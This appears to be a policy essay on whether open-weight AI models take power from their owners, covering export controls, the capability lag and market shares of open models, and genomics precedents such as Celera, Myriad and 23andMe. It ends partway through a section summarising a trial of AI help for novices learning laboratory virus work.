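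Washington also did little to create an alternative. Stan (2026) pointed out in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* that in August the White House left open-weight AI off a list of 15 technologies critical to national security. A congressional report in November urged the country to build up its own open-weight models, because cheap Chinese ones could make American companies dependent on China. In *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, Uren (2026) supported that recommendation but found the report vague about the security risks.

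Beijing may be the first to restrict the supply of model weights. In October it proposed export controls on advanced AI, and one of the thresholds is two trillion parameters (roughly, a model's weights). Shivam (2026) reports in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that foreigners could still use certain Chinese AI services over the internet. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that companies had to start registering exports of the listed technologies immediately, though it was unclear what counts as exporting a model. People who had already downloaded weights could keep using them, but they might not get the next version.

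### Limits on gatekeepers

Most of the proposed limits on gatekeepers had no legal force by the end of November 2026. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a transparent and fair process, set out in law and based on technical facts. The government's testing system was voluntary and unpublished. US export-control law largely exempts decisions like the June order from the usual court review of agency actions, although companies can still challenge an order as unconstitutional.

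The deadlines and independent appeals that Bloomfield and colleagues propose for virus data could also help here. Some American regulators already let people appeal to independent tribunals. A similar tribunal for AI could require officials to give reasons within days, and could examine secret evidence in private if necessary. Anthropic has promised to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating how serious it is when someone finds a way around a model's safeguards. A tribunal could use such a scale to judge whether a flaw was serious enough to justify a shutdown, though it would be better if the companies under review didn't write it alone.

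The protections that existed were mostly practical. Before Fable's release, Anthropic's own staff, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private organisations together spent thousands of hours trying to get round its safeguards. Because suppliers competed, few customers depended on one company for everything. Customers who lost Fable in June could also run an open-weight model on their own machines, where neither Anthropic nor the Commerce Department could switch it off. To limit a gatekeeper's power in this way, an open model has to be good enough for the work people need to do, but it doesn't have to be the best available.

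## Does opening AI models take power from their owners?

The owner of a closed model has less power over its customers if they can download something that does the same work. Whether they can depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, found that the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones between January and late May 2026. It had found a lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

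### How far behind open models are

Epoch combines the results of many tests into one score per model. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. To judge this, Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results. It used a lenient threshold, counting an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. If an open model had needed the higher score outright, the lag would have been six months.

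Even six months may understate how far open models trail closed ones. Epoch AI warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers work harder on the public ones. *How far behind are open models* compares separate sets of public and private tests and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Closed developers also withhold some of their best models, as Anthropic did with Mythos, and Epoch can only score models with enough public results. For cyber skills, Epoch's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months.

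Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reached 4.4 months by a different method. It used data from METR, a non-profit that times skilled people on various tasks and then finds the length of task that an AI model completes half the time. Mozilla fitted trends to these results and found that the length doubled every 5.5 months for closed models. The tasks that an open model can do are therefore shorter by a factor of

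2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.74.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could complete half of the tasks that take a person about 12 hours, so an open model 4.4 months behind it would complete half of those that take about seven. Mozilla concludes that both open and closed models can do tasks of under eight hours and that neither can do tasks of over twelve. The real boundary is less sharp, because a model that completes half the tasks of a given length also fails the other half, and it completes some longer ones. But a business whose tasks take a person an hour or two would often notice little difference between open and closed models.

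The same lag in months is a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. The table shows how many times longer the leading model's tasks would be than the lagging model's. The second column uses Mozilla's lag, and the third uses eight months, which is roughly what Epoch's estimate becomes if public tests understate the lag by half.

| Task length doubles every | 4.4 months behind | 8 months behind |
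|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 1.7 times | 2.7 times |
| 3.9 months | 2.2 times | 4.1 times |
| 2 months | 4.6 times | 16 times |
| 1 month | 21 times | 256 times |

Mozilla found a doubling time of 3.9 months for open models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up with closed ones in about 11 months. I would not expect this on the basis of two fitted lines, and the lag Epoch measured grew slightly over the period when it should have been shrinking. Open developers also learn much from closed models, which helps them follow those models but not overtake them.

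A short lag could give a model's owner a large lead if AI began to speed up its own development. Suppose, with invented figures, that a closed model makes its owner's research ten times as fast, and that an open model reaches the same level 4.4 months later. By then the owner has made 44 months of progress at the old rate, enough for the length of task its models can do to double eight times, so its newest model can do tasks 256 times as long. Everyone can now download a model that speeds up research, but the owner has a far better one and probably more computers to run it on. Shortages of computing power might keep the real speed-up well below ten. Still, a lag measured while people do much of the research is a poor guide to the exclusive access that Forethought fears.

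### A third of the use and 4% of the money

Krikorian's claim that open models do a third of the world's AI work and earn 4% of the money is based on much narrower data than it implies. The two figures also seem to come from different counts.

The third comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can send requests to hundreds of models. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) measured the marketplace's traffic in tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. Open-weight models' share of that traffic had grown to about a third by late 2025. The researchers worked for OpenRouter and for Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in start-ups that build on open models.

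The 4% matches a finding by Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue. In *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era*, Nagle (2025) explains that closed models had about 80% of use on OpenRouter and 96% of revenue, which leaves open models with about 20% of use and 4% of revenue. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites Mozilla's report for the same two open-model figures. These shares mean that closed models earned about six times as much per token, which agrees with Nagle's finding that they cost six times as much on average. If open models had a third of use and still earned 4% of revenue, closed models would have earned twelve times as much per token.

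Two more counts help show how much the answer depends on who is asked and when. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) compares a share of tokens from Demirer, Fradkin, Tadelis and Peng (2025) with the same models' share of money. Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025), in *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, surveyed 495 people who make decisions about AI at American companies.

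| Count | Period | Open share of tokens | Open share of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nagle, OpenRouter | Published November 2025 | About 20% | 4% |
| Aubakirova and colleagues, OpenRouter | Late 2025 | About 33% | Not given |
| *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, OpenRouter | Published 2025 (tokens) and 2026 (money) | About 48% | About 15% |
| Tully and colleagues, US companies | November 2025 | Not given | 11% |

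OpenRouter handles only about 1% of world spending on API access to AI models. People who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic don't appear in its data, and neither do hospitals that run a model on their own machines. Its customers have also chosen a service that makes it easy to try many models, so they are probably more willing than most to use open ones.

The 88% figure for three closed providers comes from Tully and colleagues at the investment firm Menlo Ventures. They describe it as a share of use by American companies, but it is an estimate of spending. They asked how much of each company's AI work went to each model, weighted the answers by the company's scale, and checked the results against published accounts where they could. Anthropic came out at 40%, OpenAI at 27% and Google at 21%. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, and a survey by a rival investor, a16z, gives a very different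 order. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* puts OpenAI alone at about 56% of companies' spending. It is therefore uncertain which provider leads, but in both surveys large companies spend most of their money on a few closed models.

Closed AI companies can lose market share while their business grows. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) estimates that closed models from the four top American laboratories fell from 64% of OpenRouter's tokens in January 2025 to 23% in July 2026. Over the same 18 months, their use grew nearly fortyfold because the whole market grew more than a hundredfold. Open models accounted for most of the market's growth.

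The evidence on how easily users switch models is also mixed. Aubakirova and colleagues found that new open models gained many users within weeks, and inferred that switching is easy. But *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* found that only 35.8% of applications on OpenRouter used more than one model in the latest month. The typical application sent all its tokens to one model. New applications may account for much of the quick uptake, while older ones keep using the same models.

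### What Kimi K3 changed

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. It came closer to the leading closed models than any model in Epoch's four-month estimate, which stopped in May. In Mozilla's first report, the best open model scored 67.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work at a computer's command line, against 83.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (Carey, 2026, *Mozilla Report*). In the September edition, K3 scored 88.3% and OpenAI's newer Sol model 88.8%.

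K3 was less impressive on professional work graded by experts, where Anthropic's Fable 5 led it by 92 Elo points. A lead of that size would normally mean winning about 63% of direct comparisons. Most of these results also come from the companies that sell the models. Even so, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judged that K3 and another Chinese model, GLM 5.3, could do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth. By contrast, they thought nobody had used DeepSeek's celebrated R1 for economically valuable work.

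An effect on prices is harder to find. Open models had already helped to lower them a great deal. Business Standard (2026) reported Mozilla's finding that the price of GPT-4-level ability fell from $20 to $0.40 per million tokens in three years, and that Meta's Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek's models forced much of that fall. But the newest open models are no longer so cheap. *Open weights are quietly closing up*, written before K3, says that companies generally hosted open models for less than a tenth of the price of leading closed ones. In September, Mozilla put the price of the best open model at 60% of the leading closed model's. DeepSeek more than doubled its output price in August, the first such rise that Mozilla recorded for an open model. Developers can evidently charge more for open models that nearly match the best closed ones.

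Adoption did rise that summer, though K3 was only one of several strong Chinese models. In August, an open model led OpenRouter's weekly requests for the first time, but it was DeepSeek's model rather than K3. Google had held first place for 51 weeks.

### Power moves to China as well as to users

By Mozilla's count, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in August, measured by tokens, had open weights, and seven of those eight were Chinese. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that Chinese models made up 60.5% of open-weight use in the research papers it studied from 2026. Alibaba's Qwen alone accounted for nearly half, while OpenAI's open-weight models appeared in 0.7% of papers.

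China now has more suppliers of open models. In late 2024, two DeepSeek models accounted for over half of all open-weight tokens on OpenRouter. A year later, according to Aubakirova and colleagues, no model had more than a quarter, and five to seven models shared most of the use. None of these companies can raise its price much without losing users to another.

Chinese AI companies also answer to one government. The export controls that Beijing proposed in October would set a threshold of two trillion parameters, low enough to cover K3. Keeping five Chinese models ready protects an American business well if one company changes its terms, but gives it little protection against an order that covers all five.

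Beijing has less power over models that people have already downloaded. It can influence their answers about Chinese politics through the developers who train them, but users can fine-tune a copy to answer differently. Chinese open weights therefore give users abroad some independence that they would lack as customers of a closed Chinese service. They also give China influence over the next version, while American companies lose some influence. Releasing the weights thus disperses some power and transfers some to China. Countries without a leading developer of their own have the most to gain, since they depended on foreign suppliers anyway.

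### Computing power, data and distribution

The best-known argument that opening AI models does not take power from their owners comes from David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West, in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (*Nature*, 2024). They examine what people need to build and sell a model: computing power, data, human labour to prepare the data, software frameworks and a way of reaching customers. A few large companies control most of these. Meta and Google, for instance, created the two main frameworks, PyTorch and TensorFlow, and benefit when outsiders build things that work with their systems. Widder, Whittaker and West accept that open models can be easier to inspect and reuse, but deny that this is enough to create competition. They also accuse companies of using the word "open" to avoid regulation.

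The next two years proved them right about data. Outsiders had more models to use but less of the information they would need to build a successor. None of the sixteen notable open releases that Mozilla examined in August 2026 came with the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and found that developers were disclosing less about their data. In 2025, open-weight models overtook truly open-source ones on the site for the first time.

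The argument about computing power needs more qualification. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, a predecessor of K3, with about one-eleventh of the computing power OpenAI used for GPT-5, yet K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch's scale, close to GPT-5's 150. The estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, and K2.5 came out five months later, so Moonshot could learn from what others had done in the meantime. But if the figures are even roughly right, a company could get close to the leaders with far fewer chips, and Widder and her co-authors gave little reason to expect that.

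Most users of the largest open models must rent computers to run them. If each of K3's 2.8 trillion parameters takes up half a byte, the file is 1.4 terabytes, far more than one AI chip can hold in memory. Mozilla found that the best model that fits on one server scores ten points below the leading model on a common index, and the best that fits on one chip scores 23 points below it. Users who rent can choose among dozens of companies that host the same open model, whereas the owner of a closed model decides who may sell it. Open weights therefore move some business from AI developers to owners of data centres, while the chip maker earns money from both.

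Closed models still have an advantage in distribution. In Mozilla's survey, 79% of developers used open models and 71% used closed ones, but projects with open models were 12 percentage points less likely to reach real use. People who gave up on open models mostly blamed the work of running them. Closed services usually come with security certificates, legal commitments and support, which a bank may value more than a slightly better test score. Nagle found that developers chose closed models even when an open one was cheaper and better on the measures he had. He suspects that habit, trust and legal worries explain this, and some of those are good reasons to pay more.

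### Meta's retreat and Nvidia's purchase

No company is obliged to keep publishing its models' weights. Meta was for years the leading American supplier of open models, but in April 2026 it released its new flagship, Muse Spark, without publishing the weights. In August it released a separate open-weight model, Muse Glimmer (*Meta's newest open-weight AI model 'Muse Glimmer' launched*, Hindustan Times, 2026). Other suppliers had also become more restrictive. *Open weights are quietly closing up* describes Alibaba offering some models first or only as a service. The licence for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 requires very large products to display the model's name, though DeepSeek loosened its terms.

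Meta's slowdown had visible effects before Muse Spark. Meta released no major Llama model after April 2025, and Tully and colleagues think this helped to cut open models' share of American companies' spending from 19% to 11% in a year. Existing copies of Llama still worked, but companies apparently wanted newer models and were reluctant to get them from China, whose open models had about 1% of the market. Developers on OpenRouter were less cautious and moved to Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi. Meta's slowdown therefore strengthened the closed companies mainly among buyers who distrusted the Chinese replacements.

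If every supplier stopped releasing open models, the existing weights would protect users for a while. If the length of tasks that closed models can complete keeps doubling every 5.5 months, an open model that starts 4.4 months behind would after a year be limited to tasks about an eighth as long as the leading model's. It could still easily sort a hospital's letters, but it might not be good enough for a software company whose competitors used the newest models.

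The places where people find models are changing owners too. In September 2026 Nvidia confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and promised to leave it open (The Next Web, *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn and promises to leave it open*). Stripe, a payments company, had agreed in August to buy OpenRouter. Nvidia has a good commercial reason to keep its promise, since every open model needs chips to run. But the same interest could lead it to favour models and software that work best on its own chips, and a government that wanted a model taken down would have one large company to pressure.

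This dependence is less serious than dependence on a model's developer. Anyone with a copy of the weights can put it on another site, whereas only Meta could publish Muse Spark. Nvidia gains influence over what people notice and find convenient, along with a detailed view of who downloads what. Both are valuable, but customers can leave fairly easily.

### Freedom for developers

The history of open-source software suggests who is likely to benefit most from open AI models. Kelkar (2026), in *The open-weight AI movement can learn a lot from the history*, recalls that the early users of computers were often research laboratories that wrote their own programs. In the 1970s, AT&T's Bell Labs licensed the UNIX operating system for as little as $150 to universities, whose programmers changed it to suit themselves. Using a computer and programming it were then much the same. The free software movement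 later set out to preserve users' freedom, but by then most users could not program. Kelkar argues that open source ended up freeing developers instead.

Open weights seem to give more power to programmers and the companies that employ them than to the people affected by the models. A programmer can change an open model's behaviour, and a company with programmers can leave its supplier. But a person who talks to the finished product usually can't tell which model it runs on. Workers whose employer downloads Qwen to set their shifts could lose some protection, because no outside supplier can forbid the employer to use the model for something harmful.

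Owners therefore most clearly lose power over customers who have technical staff. They can no longer charge these customers whatever they like for ordinary work, change a model without warning or cut it off completely. The amounts may be modest so far. Nagle and Yue estimate that if open models disappeared, users would spend between $350 million and $1.23 billion more on running models. They also estimate that users could save $24.8 billion a year by always choosing the best value. This second figure is probably much too high because it leaves out the value of trust and support, but judging by the first, most customers still seem not to be using the freedom they have.

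Open weights have much less effect on an owner's power over people who aren't its customers, or on what it can do with an unreleased model, and they don't give anyone else its computers. A four-month lag is short for a business choosing a supplier, but it may be long enough for a group that needs a decisive advantage only once.

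## What ownership and openness have done in genomics

Genomics has a longer record than AI of what a temporary lead is worth. Celera, an American company, had raced the publicly funded Human Genome Project to read the whole human genome. In 2001 drug companies were paying Celera $5 million to $15 million a year for human gene sequences they knew would be free within two years.

### The race to read the human genome

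The Human Genome Project began in 1990, and its leaders planned to finish by 2005. In May 1998 the scientist Craig Venter launched Celera, which aimed to sequence the human genome in three years. The project's leaders then moved their deadline to 2003 and promised a rough draft sooner. According to the economist Heidi Williams in *Intellectual property rights and innovation* (2012), many observers thought Celera's arrival had prompted the change. Celera and the project both published drafts in February 2001. Celera then stopped sequencing, but the project's public laboratories continued until April 2003 and re-sequenced every gene in Celera's draft.

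The public laboratories worked under the Bermuda Principles. In 1996 the heads of the largest ones met in Bermuda and agreed to post each new sequence on an open website within 24 hours. The previous American policy had allowed six months. Laboratories had good reason to comply because they could expect any delay to hurt their next grant application. The stated aim was to encourage research and benefit society, though Williams cites an argument that the rules were also a way to discourage gene patents.

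Celera had no such obligation. It could use everything the public project posted, and its 2001 draft combined public sequences with its own. The public project could not do the same, because anyone who looked at Celera's data had to agree not to redistribute it. Academics could use the data free for non-commercial research. Universities that wanted fuller access paid $7,500 to $15,000 per laboratory, and anyone who made a commercial discovery with the data had to negotiate a licence. Venter said three drug companies that had signed up "didn't want to wait for it".

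### What Celera's ownership cost

Williams used this episode to measure how ownership affects later research. Of 27,882 known human genes, 1,682 (about 6%) were at first available only from Celera. She compared them with 2,851 genes that the public project had released in 2001, the year of Celera's draft. By 2009, scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers per Celera gene on how it affects disease or other traits, compared with 2.1 per public gene. Laboratories offered diagnostic tests for 3.0% of the Celera genes and 5.4% of the public genes.

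This comparison may be unfair to Celera. The public project deliberately targeted genes with known medical importance, such as the one behind Huntington's disease, so Celera's genes may have been less interesting to begin with. Williams therefore adjusted for the number of papers on each gene before 2001. She also followed individual genes over time to see whether research increased once they became public. The table gives the shortfall under Celera's ownership as a percentage of the average for all genes, calculated from her results.

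| Outcome | Simple comparison | Adjusted for earlier papers | Same genes over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published papers | 40% | 15% | 45% |
| At least some evidence linking the gene to a trait | 36% | 35% | 22% |
| Strong evidence of a link | 33% | 21% | Not measured |
| Use in a diagnostic test | 38% | 23% | Not measured |

Williams summarises the effect as a fall of 20 to 30%, which is a reasonable middle figure, but the estimates in the last two columns range from 15% to 45%. Using the simple comparison, she also calculates that Celera's genes would have had about 1,400 more papers and 40 more tests by 2009 if scientists had studied them as much as the others. Using the adjusted gaps, the figures are about 550 papers and 24 tests.

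Williams's most convincing evidence comes from comparing Celera's genes with one another. The public project re-sequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003, and she found no sign that it had started with the more promising ones. Scientists were soon publishing at about the same rate on both groups. But they knew less about the genes that became public in 2003, and that gap was still there when her data ended in 2009. Her results are consistent with a permanent loss of one year of research for each extra year of ownership.

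Companies with good ideas for tests often failed to reach deals with Celera, even though a deal could in theory have left both sides better off. Williams suggests several reasons. Companies seem to have usually negotiated after paying for their research, when they had too much to lose by walking away, so Celera could demand more. They also had to reveal their ideas to Celera, which made its own tests and could copy the ideas. Academics had free access to the data but did not always trust the terms. One scientist told Williams she was unsure whether she could share the data with her graduate students.

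The study does not show that the world would have been better off without Celera. Scientists who avoided its genes may have done equally useful work on others. Celera may also have made the public project faster, and a rough calculation suggests that a small acceleration would have been enough to make up for the loss. Celera held 1,047 genes for about one year and 635 for about two, or 2,317 gene-years in all. If each of those cost a year of research, and all genes matter equally, Celera would have had to bring forward the other 26,200 genes by an average of

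2,317 ÷ 26,200 ≈ 0.09 years,

or about a month. The public deadline moved by two years. Williams points to a way of getting both benefits, which is for a public body to pay a company like Celera a lump sum and release its data at once.

### Why gene patents seem to have mattered less

Patents on genes appear to have done less harm than the contracts Celera mainly used to protect its sequences. In *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, Sampat and Williams (2019) matched the sequences claimed in American patent applications with later research and commercial investment. They found that patented genes had looked more valuable even before anyone patented them, so a simple comparison with unpatented genes would be misleading. Instead, they compared genes in successful applications with genes in unsuccessful ones. They also used differences in leniency between patent examiners, which make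 the outcome partly a matter of luck. Both methods suggested that gene patents had, on average, no important effect on later innovation.

The two studies can both be right because patents and Celera's contract restrict different things. A patented gene's sequence is still public, and patent owners rarely sue academics for using it. Celera's users had to accept restrictions before they could see the data. Other research that Williams cites fits this explanation. In surveys, biomedical scientists said they changed projects when they could not get materials, data or software. When DuPont's restrictions on certain genetically engineered mice ended, citations to papers about those mice rose by 20 to 40%.

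The studies also used different comparison groups. Williams compared Celera's genes with genes that had been public from the start. Sampat and Williams compared patented genes with genes whose patent applications had failed. If merely applying for a patent deters other researchers, it would do so in both groups, so the second comparison would not show the effect. Even so, the evidence suggests that restricted access to data is a greater concern than patents for anyone who wants more research.

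### Myriad and the price of a cancer test

A single patent can matter much more than the average one. Myriad Genetics, a Utah company, held patents on two genes, BRCA1 and BRCA2. Harmful variants in either gene greatly increase a woman's risk of breast and ovarian cancer, and some healthy women who carry them have their breasts or ovaries removed. Myriad used its patents to stop other American laboratories from selling tests for these variants, and charged more than $3,000 for a full test. A woman who wanted a second laboratory to confirm her result before surgery had great difficulty finding one.

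On 13 June 2013 the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously, in *Association for Molecular Pathology v. Myriad Genetics*, that nobody can patent a piece of natural DNA just by isolating it. Companies could still patent complementary DNA, a laboratory-made form that leaves out parts of the natural gene. Within hours, competitors announced BRCA tests, including one for $995. Myriad sued several of these competitors over its remaining patents but lost on appeal in 2014. A year later a start-up offered a test of 19 genes, including both BRCA genes, for $249.

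The ruling was only one reason for this fall in price. The cost of sequencing had been dropping for years, and Myriad's main patents would soon have begun to expire. But without the ruling, Myriad could have kept most of the cheaper tests off the American market until those patents expired.

Myriad still had its data after it lost its patents. Laboratories that read a BRCA gene sometimes find a rare variant and don't know whether it is dangerous. The best way to find out is to look at other people who have it. Myriad had tested about a million people and had stopped contributing its findings to a public database in the mid-2000s. It claimed that only about 3% of its tests found a variant it could not interpret, while laboratories in Europe reported rates several times higher. Patients therefore had a reason to choose Myriad's test over a cheaper one.

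Clinics and patients made part of Myriad's private data public by sending copies of its reports, with names removed, to ClinVar, a free database run by the US National Institutes of Health. The reports gave other laboratories Myriad's conclusions about many genetic variants, but not the family histories behind them. Competitors of companies with closed AI models do something similar through distillation, which means training their own models on a closed model's outputs.

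### Who got 23andMe's data

If a company that holds genetic data goes bankrupt, a court may have to decide who gets the data. 23andMe had about 13 million customers, and more than 80% of them had agreed to let researchers use their data. In 2023 hackers obtained personal data on about 7 million customers. The resulting legal claims contributed to the company's bankruptcy in March 2025.

Seven bidders took part in an auction that May, and the drug company Regeneron won with $256 million. The runner-up, at $146 million, was TTAM Research Institute, a non-profit that 23andMe's co-founder and former chief executive, Anne Wojcicki, had set up to buy the business. TTAM then raised its bid to $305 million, and Regeneron did not go higher, according to the opinion of the US Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri in *In re 23andMe Holding Co* (2025). TTAM paid about $23 per customer,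 a price that also covered the company's other assets.

Customers could not veto the sale of 23andMe. In every version of its privacy statement since 2007, the company had said that it might sell their information along with the business, but in some versions it also said that it did not sell personal information without explicit consent. A court-appointed privacy expert could not say with certainty whether the sale was consistent with these promises. He recommended asking each customer for consent, or at least forbidding the buyer to use anyone's data until that person agreed.

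More than 30 states objected to the sale, and five never dropped their objections. Their laws required a genetic-testing company to get a customer's consent before giving the customer's data to certain third parties. 23andMe avoided this requirement by moving the data into a new subsidiary and selling the subsidiary to TTAM. Judge Brian Walsh ruled that the subsidiary was not a third party and approved the sale. Robert Lawless, a bankruptcy scholar, said in Bloomberg Government's *23andMe’s Genetic Data Sale Shifts Privacy Scrutiny to Buyer* (2025) that these laws did not seem to cover a change in a company's ownership, and that none would have applied if 23andMe had sold its shares outside bankruptcy. California appealed, but a district judge found no evidence that Walsh had abused his discretion, according to Bloomberg Law's *23andMe Sale to Proceed as California Continues Appeal*.

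23andMe's customers could opt out of research, delete their accounts and have the company destroy their saliva samples. About 1.9 million people, roughly one in eight customers, deleted their accounts during the bankruptcy. The states that objected also won protections for those who stayed. TTAM agreed to preserve customers' right to delete their data permanently and to have outside auditors check its security every year, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison issues updated consumer alert about 23andMe bankruptcy* (2025). It promised not to share personal information with insurers. If TTAM fails or changes hands, it can transfer the genetic data only to an American organisation that adopts the same privacy policies, according to 23andMe (2025).

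The new owner, TTAM, which renamed itself 23andMe Research Institute, has been adding to the database's value. In May 2026 it announced that customers testing a new service could connect their medical records to their DNA (23andMe, 2026). It says that by October it had more than 11 million research participants and was offering scientists genetic data linked to health data, with names removed. A non-profit cannot pay out its profits to an owner, but one person can still control it. At the time of the sale, Wojcicki and her affiliates provided all of TTAM's funding, and she was its chief executive and one of its three directors.

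### What companies get from UK Biobank

UK Biobank, a British charity, holds the same kind of data on different terms. Between 2006 and 2010 it recruited half a million volunteers aged 40 to 69, who gave samples and allowed it to follow their health records. Researchers anywhere in the world can apply to use the data for health research in the public interest. Companies and universities apply under the same rules, pay a fee, and are expected to publish their findings and return their results for others to use. A company can patent a drug it develops with the data but cannot buy the data.

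A company can, however, buy a head start, as Celera's customers did. Regeneron and other drug companies paid to sequence the protein-coding parts of the volunteers' DNA, and in return could use the results for several months before other researchers. UK Biobank got sequences it would have struggled to afford, and everyone knew from the start that other researchers would get them too. By contrast, when the drug company GSK invested $300 million in 23andMe in 2018, it became the only company that could work with 23andMe on finding drug targets.

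As with Jefferson's GUS test, equal terms still favour large companies, which can afford the trials that turn a finding into a medicine. UK Biobank's volunteers can withdraw but cannot choose which companies use their data. Still, its terms show that a public body can charge companies and let them profit without giving any of them control.

### AlphaFold 3 and its open rebuilds

Since 1971 biologists have deposited protein structures in the Protein Data Bank, a free public archive. Working out a single structure could take years of laboratory work, often publicly funded. Google DeepMind trained its AlphaFold models largely on this archive. AlphaFold 3 could predict how proteins fit together with other molecules, including potential drugs, which made it more commercially valuable than earlier versions.

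DeepMind published AlphaFold 3 in *Nature* in May 2024 without its code. Outsiders could use it only through a website, which had a daily limit and did not let them test most drug-like molecules of their own. Many scientists protested that they couldn't check or build on the work. That November DeepMind released the code and offered the weights to academics who applied, but only for non-commercial use.

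By then other groups were rebuilding the model from the published description. In the same month, scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released Boltz-1, which companies could use as well. Such models have come close to fully matching AlphaFold 3, according to *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI* (2026), a *Nature* news report republished by Scientific American. The next version, Boltz-2, could also predict how tightly a potential drug binds to a protein, which normally takes much slower physics-based calculations.

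DeepMind's drug-discovery spin-off, Isomorphic Labs, then moved ahead again with a system called IsoDDE, which it announced in February 2026. The company's 27-page report described the results but included little about how to reproduce them. The company says IsoDDE predicts binding better than Boltz-2 and the physics-based methods. Mohammed AlQuraishi, who is working on open versions of AlphaFold at Columbia University, called it a major advance but said that "we know nothing of the details". Even the results may be incomplete, since Isomorphic Labs called them a preview of "a subset" of the system's capabilities. The company says it raised $2.1 billion in May.

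Other companies have also started to keep their best tools private. Chai Discovery released a rebuild of AlphaFold 3 in 2024, but in 2025 it offered its successor, which designs antibodies, only to selected partners. Drug companies including AbbVie and Johnson & Johnson joined a project to fine-tune OpenFold3, the open model from AlQuraishi's group and others, on their unpublished structures. They arranged the training so that no company had to show its structures to the others.

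Whether open groups can catch up with IsoDDE depends partly on how much private data contributed to it. Diego del Alamo, a structural biologist at the drug company Takeda, noted that Isomorphic had worked hard to partner with companies that might share their unpublished structures, so outsiders can't tell how much such data helped. Gabriele Corso, one of the developers of Boltz-2, doubts that private data was essential, because his team is still making large gains with public data. If he is right, Isomorphic's lead may be as temporary as AlphaFold 3's, but otherwise open groups will need better algorithms and new laboratory data, which is much harder to get.

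### How open data feeds closed tools

Public research helped build nearly all of these private assets. Celera used sequences the public project had posted overnight, and Isomorphic builds on half a century of deposits in the Protein Data Bank. Myriad's search for BRCA1 followed publicly funded work that had already located the gene on chromosome 17. Jefferson complained that the same thing happened in plant biotechnology.

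Closing the public data would be a poor response because the people rebuilding Isomorphic's tools depend on free data, while Isomorphic can afford to license data or commission experiments. It may be better to attach conditions to the data, as UK Biobank does by requiring researchers to return their results. But conditions are harder to enforce when anyone can download the data anonymously, and strict ones could drive away companies with the money and skills to produce useful medicines.

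How long a company kept its lead depended on whether others could reproduce what it owned. Celera's lead lasted about two years because public laboratories were already sequencing the same genes. AlphaFold 3's lead lasted about six months for many uses because the training data and a description of the method were public. Myriad's advantage from its private data outlasted its patents because a rival would have had to test hundreds of thousands of people to match that data. If AI developers come to depend on private laboratory data as Myriad did, publishing algorithms and even weights will help competitors less.

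None of these owners came close to dominating a society. Myriad could overcharge patients, but a single Supreme Court ruling invalidated its main patent claims. Celera could slow research on 6% of genes until a public project overtook it. 23andMe held the DNA of 13 million people and couldn't pay its debts. These cases cover three of the genomic routes to power described earlier: patents, linked health data and private design models. In each, the owner depended on courts and paying customers. The cases provide no evidence about heritable advantages, and very little about a future model that could design a weapon or the only cure for an epidemic.

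They also involve private companies in countries with working courts, where domination was least likely. In the 2010s Chinese authorities collected DNA from millions of people in Xinjiang, many of them Uyghurs who had no real chance to refuse. The state already controlled the population there through police and detention camps, and the genetic data added to that control.

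## How much open language models add to the risk of misuse

Celera and Myriad did harm by restricting access, but opponents of open release fear that a language model anyone can download will help an untrained person make a dangerous virus or break into a hospital's computers. Developers often test models with written questions, but a high score doesn't show what a beginner could do with the model's help.

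### A trial with 153 beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners in a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025, the researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. The participants had eight weeks to teach themselves five tasks that together model the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one common in gene therapy. They received no laboratory training except in safety. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

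Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, as did five in the internet group (6.6%), who worked without AI. That difference could easily be chance. The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks. Its clearest advantage was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 laboratory steps.

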